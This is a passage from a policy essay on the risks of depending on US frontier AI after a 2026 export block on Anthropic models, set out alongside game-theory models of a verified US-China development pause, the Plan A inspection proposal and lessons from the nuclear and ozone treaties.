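On June 26 a second letter let approved partners use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Foreign users of Mythos 5 had less certainty. Anthropic announced on June 30 that some American organizations had regained access and that it was still working with the government to include more partners at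 home and abroad.

Before the order, organizations in more than 15 countries had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems. They included healthcare, power and water providers, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The article also reports that leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, discussed letting trusted countries or companies keep access.

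Allies got no special treatment. British officials lobbied for an exemption but had "zero chance" of getting one, according to a source quoted in Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026). vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* reports that the prime minister's spokesman denied Britain had asked. The European Commission's spokesman said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU opened talks with the White House. French politicians called for more support for Mistral, and one of them, the presidential candidate Gabriel Attal, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

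In September, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not get to test either company's next models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to wait for an American review. The British government also ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which recounts Financial Times reporting.

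In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

### How safe is it to rely on foreign AI?

The June cutoff did little economic harm. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few businesses had come to depend on it, and AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available. European governments had also not yet built American models deeply into public services. A rough formula separates what made this case mild from what could make another one serious:

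loss = gain from AI × share of the gain lost × length of the cutoff in years

If AI already raised European output by 1%, and losing Fable 5 removed a tenth of that gain for 19 days, the loss would be about 0.005% of a year's output. Suppose instead that AI raised output by 10% and the United States withdrew all its models for a year, leaving substitutes that provided half the gain. The loss would be 5% of a year's output. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the danger grows as countries adopt more AI.

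A country can protect itself by using several suppliers, though that helps little if they are all American. Open-weight models are safer because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but the country needs enough compute to run them. Data centers built in Europe by American companies would not be enough. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out that Washington could still order those companies to cut off their services. Europeans also can't copy the best models as people once copied encryption software, because the developers keep the models on their own computers, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026).

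Countries that buy AI also have some power over those that sell it. The United States needs chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea, and its AI companies want European customers. It would risk losing these supplies and customers if it cut off its allies for long. Many British businesses seem willing to risk depending on foreign AI. In a survey reported by Birchall, 46% of British organizations said that political instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home markets, but 43% of respondents said that cost and performance mattered more.

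If the United States paused alone and fell behind, it would be in a harder position than Britain is now, because the better models would most likely come from China. American companies might download Chinese open-weight models, but the government could hardly trust those models with secret work, and Chinese developers could stop releasing them. The United States would therefore need to keep its existing models and enough compute to run them, which a pause on training would allow.

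### Nine times as many AI workers

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that the United States could stay ahead even if Chinese models became equally good. If every copy of a model needs the same compute, a country with nine times as much compute can run nine times as many copies. The extra copies could do more work in the economy, and in a conflict several AI defenders could oppose each AI attacker.

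Parrack calls nine a minimum and suggests that the ratio could be about 17. If China has one unit of compute and puts half into research, it has 0.5 left for deployment. The United States, with nine units, could match that research with 0.5 of its own and have 8.5 left, which is 17 times as much. This assumes that American companies don't duplicate each other's work. If five of them each spent 0.5 on research, the ratio would be 13.

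Weak links elsewhere in the economy would limit what these extra workers could add. Suppose AI accounts for a tenth of all production costs and the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else is one half. Nine times as much AI would then raise output by about 10%, and an unlimited amount by only 11%. American data centers also serve customers worldwide, so the US advantage in AI used at home is smaller than nine to one.

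The argument also weakens if Chinese models become better or cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* estimates that better methods make inference about three times cheaper each year. If that continues, a country whose methods were two years ahead could do the same work with about a ninth of the compute. A long American pause could therefore erase the advantage, although American companies could keep improving inference and copy some of the new methods.

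Under a ban on new data centers like the one in Sanders's bill, American compute would stop growing. If Chinese compute then doubled every year despite the bill's export ban, China would have as much compute as the US in a little over three years. This is a good argument for stopping training instead of data center construction.

### The military case for speed

American officials often present AI as a military race. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that AI systems may not do what people intend.

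Prasad and Welch argue more carefully in *AI Race* that some races have a finish line, but in others a competitor has to stay ahead all the time, as Britain and Germany believed when they competed to build battleships before the First World War. In such a race, even a temporary loss of the lead can be dangerous. If Chinese leaders thought they had drawn level with the United States but would soon fall behind again, they might see a brief opportunity to attack Taiwan. Japan's leaders reasoned similarly in 1941, when they expected their dependence on America to keep growing.

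That is a serious argument against letting a rival catch up, even briefly. But Prasad and Welch's historical evidence for it is more about industry than inventions. Germany and Japan had some of the best weapons early in the Second World War, and the Allies won largely because they could produce far more. On that evidence, compute, factories and a strong economy matter more in a long war than having the best model for a few months.

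Cybersecurity is the main exception. A model that is slightly better at finding software flaws could let an attacker in before the defender knew about the weakness. Even a short delay might matter, and running many older models might not make up for it. The Amazon case is weak evidence of such an advantage, since the older models found the same flaws. But Anthropic says that without safeguards, Mythos 5 exceeds all but the most skilled human experts.

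Arbel and Tokson think officials have misdescribed the AI competition. No invention would end it, because rivals copy new methods and continue. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival, which could start a nuclear war. Even very advanced AI might not protect the United States from China's nuclear weapons, many of which hackers could not reach through a network. If either country seemed close to such protection, the other might attack first. Arbel and Tokson accept that some military leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft, but these rest on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. By that standard, a lead in chips would last longer than a lead in models.

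Companies have also used the fear of China to oppose regulation. In 2024 Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website warning that a California bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article argues that Washington misunderstands China's aims. China's main AI plan focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention superintelligence, and the government has not pooled the country's compute for one large project. Transformer gets most of its funding from a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, so it has its own reasons to doubt the race. China could also change its plans if it saw a chance to take the lead.

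If Ding is right, though, China's emphasis on adoption is itself a challenge to the American economy. Training frontier models faster would do little to meet that challenge. American companies and schools would have to get more people to use AI well, and they could do that during a pause.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian doubts that any lead would make American politicians comfortable with slowing down, and thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. When tests show American models ahead, people point to other supposed Chinese strengths, such as talent, electricity, data or how quickly companies adopt AI. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", a goal that no particular lead would satisfy.

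Qian argues that several of these strengths do little for frontier development. China's huge stores of data, for example, are less useful than they seem, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and companies there rarely share what they collect. Raw text also matters less than it did. Pretraining, the stage that uses it, took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, but one forecast puts the share at 7% by late 2026. The worry about adoption is harder to dismiss, because adoption affects productivity and military strength even if it does not produce better models.

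A government could make the question easier to answer by tying the lead to a particular pause:

catch-up time needed = length of the pause + time to notice a rival's advance + time to train the next model

A six-month pause, plus one month to notice and five months of training, would require a catch-up time of 12 months. The earlier estimates range from about 6 to 13 months, so the United States could meet this requirement only if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models. A government could reduce the time it needs by watching foreign developers closely and keeping a training cluster ready, or it could choose a shorter pause.

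## Would a pause agreed between rivals cost less?

If the United States and China both kept to a pause, neither would lose ground to the other, but each would still lose most of the growth it would lose by pausing alone. A joint pause would also require inspections inside a rival country, which a one-sided pause would not. The table shows how the main costs would change for the United States.

| Cost | The United States pauses alone | Both countries pause |
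|---|---|---|
| Lost position | Grows with the length of the pause | None, if both comply |
| Work moving abroad | Some, mainly to China | Little, unless third countries get enough chips |
| Lost investment | About 0.3% of GDP in the first year of a training ban | At least as much, with larger losses for chip suppliers |
| Delayed benefits | Smaller if Americans can use better foreign models | The full loss, because nobody has better models |
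| Monitoring | American companies | American companies, Chinese companies and secret programs |

Delaying AI's benefits might even cost more under a joint pause. A country that pauses alone can sometimes buy or download better models built elsewhere, but if every country pauses, no one builds them. The middle estimate of 5% of a year's output for each year of delay therefore fits a joint pause better than a pause by one country.

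A joint pause can last longer than a one-sided one. In Gan's model, a leading country that pauses alone is overtaken by its rival after about 12 months. A 12-month joint pause lowers the simulated global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, only slightly below the 29% from a one-sided pause of the same length. A 24-month joint pause lowers it to 7%, but if the second country's program continues after the first country's has finished, the risk is still 79%.

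### Why both countries may race when both would rather stop

Gan describes the choice as a game between a leader and a follower, here the United States and China. Each country's payoff depends on whether it survives, how much control over advanced AI it gets, and what it spends:

payoff = (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (value of survival + share of control × value of control) − costs

In the example, survival is worth 1 and control is worth 4. The countries split control equally if they make the same choice, but a country that advances alone gets all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance.

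| American payoff, then Chinese payoff | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| The United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| The United States advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by advancing, whatever China does. If China pauses, the United States gets 3.2 by advancing instead of 2.5 by pausing, and if China advances, it gets 1.0 instead of 0.6. China faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Inspections can make a joint pause possible, but they don't guarantee it, because a country that expects its rival to cheat still does best by cheating too.

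The example also depends on both governments preferring joint restraint to a race, and they may not. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side and don't take the loss of control over AI very seriously. A government with those beliefs has little reason to sign an agreement. He expects China to become more interested if it realizes that it can't catch up, and thinks the United States may be harder to persuade because it is ahead.

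### What it takes to deter cheating

If the two countries agree to pause and monitor each other, the monitoring is useful only if it reveals a secret program while the other country still has time to respond. Gan calls this time the response window. A country that discovers cheating within the window restarts its own program, and the cheater gets 1.0, as in an open race, instead of the 3.2 it would get if its secret program succeeded.

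Two conditions then have to hold. The first sets the least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, and the second sets the most that a country would pay for:

monitoring ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ response window

monitoring ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ cost of monitoring

Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, it would expose a secret program. Cooperation holds as long as deterring a secret advance costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.032 exposures a month. At the assumed cost of 27 per unit of monitoring, that initially costs each country 0.86 out of a gain of 1.5. An agreement is therefore possible, since each country would accept the cost of up to 0.056 exposures a month.

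This is a low standard of deterrence. It gives a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, which makes cheating not worth the risk, but about two in three attempts would still succeed. Reducing that to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what the countries gain from the agreement. Politicians who had to defend the treaty in public would probably want something closer to the higher standard.

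Deterrence also fails if nobody believes the threat to restart. When Gan replaces the example's risks with the much higher ones from the simulations, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than join such a dangerous race, and no amount of monitoring helps. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after about six months. Cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. An agreement is therefore hardest to enforce for the people most afraid of AI, who have the strongest reason to want one.

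### Why growing compute shortens the time to respond

During the pause, companies keep building data centers to serve customers, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a country that starts cheating later has more chips to close it. A secret Chinese program would need 12 months to reach the frozen American level if it began on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two.

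A shorter window needs more monitoring, and if the window is short enough, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The table gives the results for a planned 36-month pause.

| Cost of monitoring | Response window needed | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the main case | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Main case | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Twice the main case | 13.8 months | Ruled out from the start |

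At half the cost, the agreement would in effect last for the whole pause, because a rival that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

An agreement ends much sooner if the leading country is slow to restart development. In the main case, cooperation ends after 14.8 months if restarting takes one month, and after 10.9 months if it takes two. An agreement that also commits both countries to the same safety research, verified by inspections, lasts until month 25.5. Agreement is harder between more evenly matched rivals. If China had as much compute as the United States but were still six months behind, an agreement could not start at all in the main case.

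These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the catastrophe risks, the cost of monitoring, the 12 months China would have in which to respond to American cheating, and the values of survival and control, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are also assumptions. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, because a cheater with more chips needs less time under almost any assumptions.

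In the game, being overtaken even briefly also counts as a serious defeat. In the underlying model, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and reaches the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, China would gain little from cheating and the agreement would be much easier to keep. Gan's assumption would be right if a temporary lead were enough to carry out a crippling cyberattack.

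### Plan A: a five-year pause with inspections

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to let AI improve under a shared ceiling. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and start again in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

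A pause at that level would delay fewer benefits than one today, because AI would already be able to do most paid work. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the economy roughly doubles every year. Much of the cost of delay would come from the slower progress between 2029 and 2035.

Inspection would start with the chips. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers both could audit. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centers would all have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Companies would also publish their research methods and the activity of their training clusters, though customers'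 conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo thinks rivals and outside scientists would notice a violation much faster than auditors who visited once a month.

Some verification needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare, while *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, says it would take a few years of serious effort. The Oxford report also points out that a country can show inspectors what its known clusters are doing but can't easily show that it has no others.

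China might have trouble accounting for all of its chips even if it were honest. Kokotajlo worries that, because of smuggling, the Chinese government may not know where they all are. American officials would hardly believe the government if it said so.

His team estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Based on the world total for the end of 2025, the untraced 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The team calculates that a secret project with that share of the chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the large open projects could do it in months, and the world would be in even more danger without an agreement. That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't protect the agreement against cheating.

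The team's figures suggest that monitoring would be cheap. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. American companies spend about $840 billion a year on data centers, so this would add at most $8.4 billion a year, while the middle estimate for the cost of delaying better AI by one year is $1.7 trillion. If these figures are right, Gan's main case, in which monitoring uses up more than half of the gain from cooperating, is too pessimistic. But neither monitoring figure accounts for the risk that inspectors might learn secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

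### Could an agreement last five years?

Plan A's pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main case. Under Gan's equations, extended to five years, cooperation would last until about month 37 if monitoring cost half what Gan assumes. For cooperation to last all five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes, because by the end a cheater would need only about a month to catch up. The comparison is loose, since Gan's countries stop at a much lower level of AI than Plan A's.

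Plan A would also make the rivals more evenly matched, since it aims to have companies in several countries reach the frontier so that no single government or company dominates. Gan finds that an agreement between equal rivals lasts 12.4 months if a cheater needs a 12-month lead to win, but cannot begin if a six-month lead is enough.

Under one proposal, if the agreement broke down, each country would destroy the other's data centers built since 2029, so that neither could race with years of extra compute. One way to make this possible is to use chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. The other is to build the new data centers abroad, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory.

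This would remove the main cause of Gan's shrinking window, provided both sides believed the threat. Kokotajlo says the economic damage would be significant from the start and would grow each year. A president might well overlook a suspected violation rather than wreck an economy that depended on those data centers, so the threat would be weakest in the last years of the pause, when it mattered most.

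The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how the two countries would watch and deter each other, but has almost nothing on how they would make joint decisions, such as when to raise the ceiling and when AI was safe enough to end the pause. The plan's designers put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Semafor compared the plan's picture of world leadership to a fairy tale. Kokotajlo replies that political limits can shift quickly, and that players in about 100 of his team's war games often agreed on a US–China shutdown, though usually too late. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

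### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026, the US and China had agreed to talk about AI risks but had not agreed to limit development. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). At their next summit, in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

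Between those summits, Amodei's call for a slowdown got a cold reception in Beijing. Asked about it on September 14, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good global governance of AI. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes several experts who saw the call as an attempt to hold China back. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running."

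The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation in the same essay. Offering China more American chips, the most obvious concession, might make a joint pause more attractive to it, and Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. But more Chinese compute would narrow the gap between the two countries, leaving less time to respond to cheating, which could make the agreement harder to keep.

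American leaders have not asked for a joint pause either. Qi reports that on September 15 House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI labs should answer for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

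Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American rule on rented compute took effect. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet next in December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

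The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use these talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. That would shorten the delay if both governments later wanted a pause. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

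### Britain's proposed compact

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts them in November 2027. Its four parts would be human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public.

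A company could comply with all four of these and still develop stronger models as fast as it liked, unless the checks found that people could no longer control the models. Independent checks would still help prepare for a pause, because they would train inspectors and get AI companies used to letting them in. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit. It has told Burnham that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

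### What nuclear and ozone treaties suggest

Supporters of an AI agreement often cite the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* answers that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since then, and that American promises to defend allies did more than the treaty to stop others. The point about American promises is strong, because South Korea and Japan had the industry to build a bomb and an ally that made it unnecessary. The four new nuclear states are weaker evidence against the treaty than they seem, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a weapon. Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s.

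The treaty is a poor model for a joint pause anyway, since it let the five leading powers keep their weapons while everyone else was asked to go without. The American and Soviet agreements to limit their own arsenals are a closer match. A 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START treaty covered three questions that are also part of Gan's game: whether inspectors would notice cheating, whether it would matter, and whether there would be time to respond.

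START and its successor, New START, limited long-range nuclear weapons for about three decades. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. *Introducing Plan A* argues from these cases that a pause should have a purpose it can achieve within a decade or two, before politics destroys the agreement.

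Muhammad Amir, a researcher on international security, makes a different objection in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. He thinks negotiators can borrow thresholds and crisis channels from nuclear arms control, but not its means of enforcement, because inspectors can't examine a model the way they examine a centrifuge. He is right about finished models and research ideas, but less convincing about training, which needs large clusters of chips that inspectors can count. Amir prefers measures that help a country whatever its rival does, such as human control over lethal force and a crisis line. These closely resemble what Trump and Xi agreed to in the autumn.

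The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful precedent. Nearly every country joined, and production of the chemicals collapsed. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's explanation that environmental treaties work when their terms make countries want to join and comply. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes.

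Ozone was an easier problem, however. A few companies made most of the chemicals and were already developing replacements, but there is no substitute for a better AI model. American officials also expected cuts to benefit the United States even if it acted alone, so the country did not face a prisoners' dilemma. And scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. When emissions of one banned gas rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China without entering any factories. A secret training run can't be detected this way, though a large one would need a lot of electricity.

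The trade restrictions may be the most useful part to copy. The United States and its allies could refuse to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to any country that stayed outside a pause. That would give most countries a strong reason to join, but China would have a weaker one if it learned to make good chips itself.

### Countries that could host the work

A joint pause would leave companies far fewer places to move to, but other countries have some compute. At the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's compute belonged to owners other than Chinese companies and the five largest American owners, and part of that quarter was also American. The non-American part might still be enough for a frontier lab if somebody gathered it in one place, and the Gulf states have the money to try. The United States could probably stop them by withholding new chips, if it were willing to upset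 its partners.

Current American rules are not designed to enforce a pause. The November rule requires a license to send chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If a pause covered only training inside the two rival countries, an American company could use that exemption to train a model in Malaysia. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover companies wherever they operated and require host countries to admit inspectors.

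Plan A gives third countries a larger role. The United States would build its new data centers within China's reach, in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build within America's reach, in a country such as Canada. The host countries would gain jobs and might also get part ownership and a right to see what the data centers were doing. Kokotajlo accepts that Canadians might refuse but says other countries would probably volunteer.

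Building in Mongolia would be slow and expensive, and would require much more new generating capacity than Johor did. A host country would also have to accept that a foreign power might seize or destroy some of its most valuable buildings. Codes built into the chips would avoid most of these problems, but only if each country trusted that the other had not bypassed the codes.
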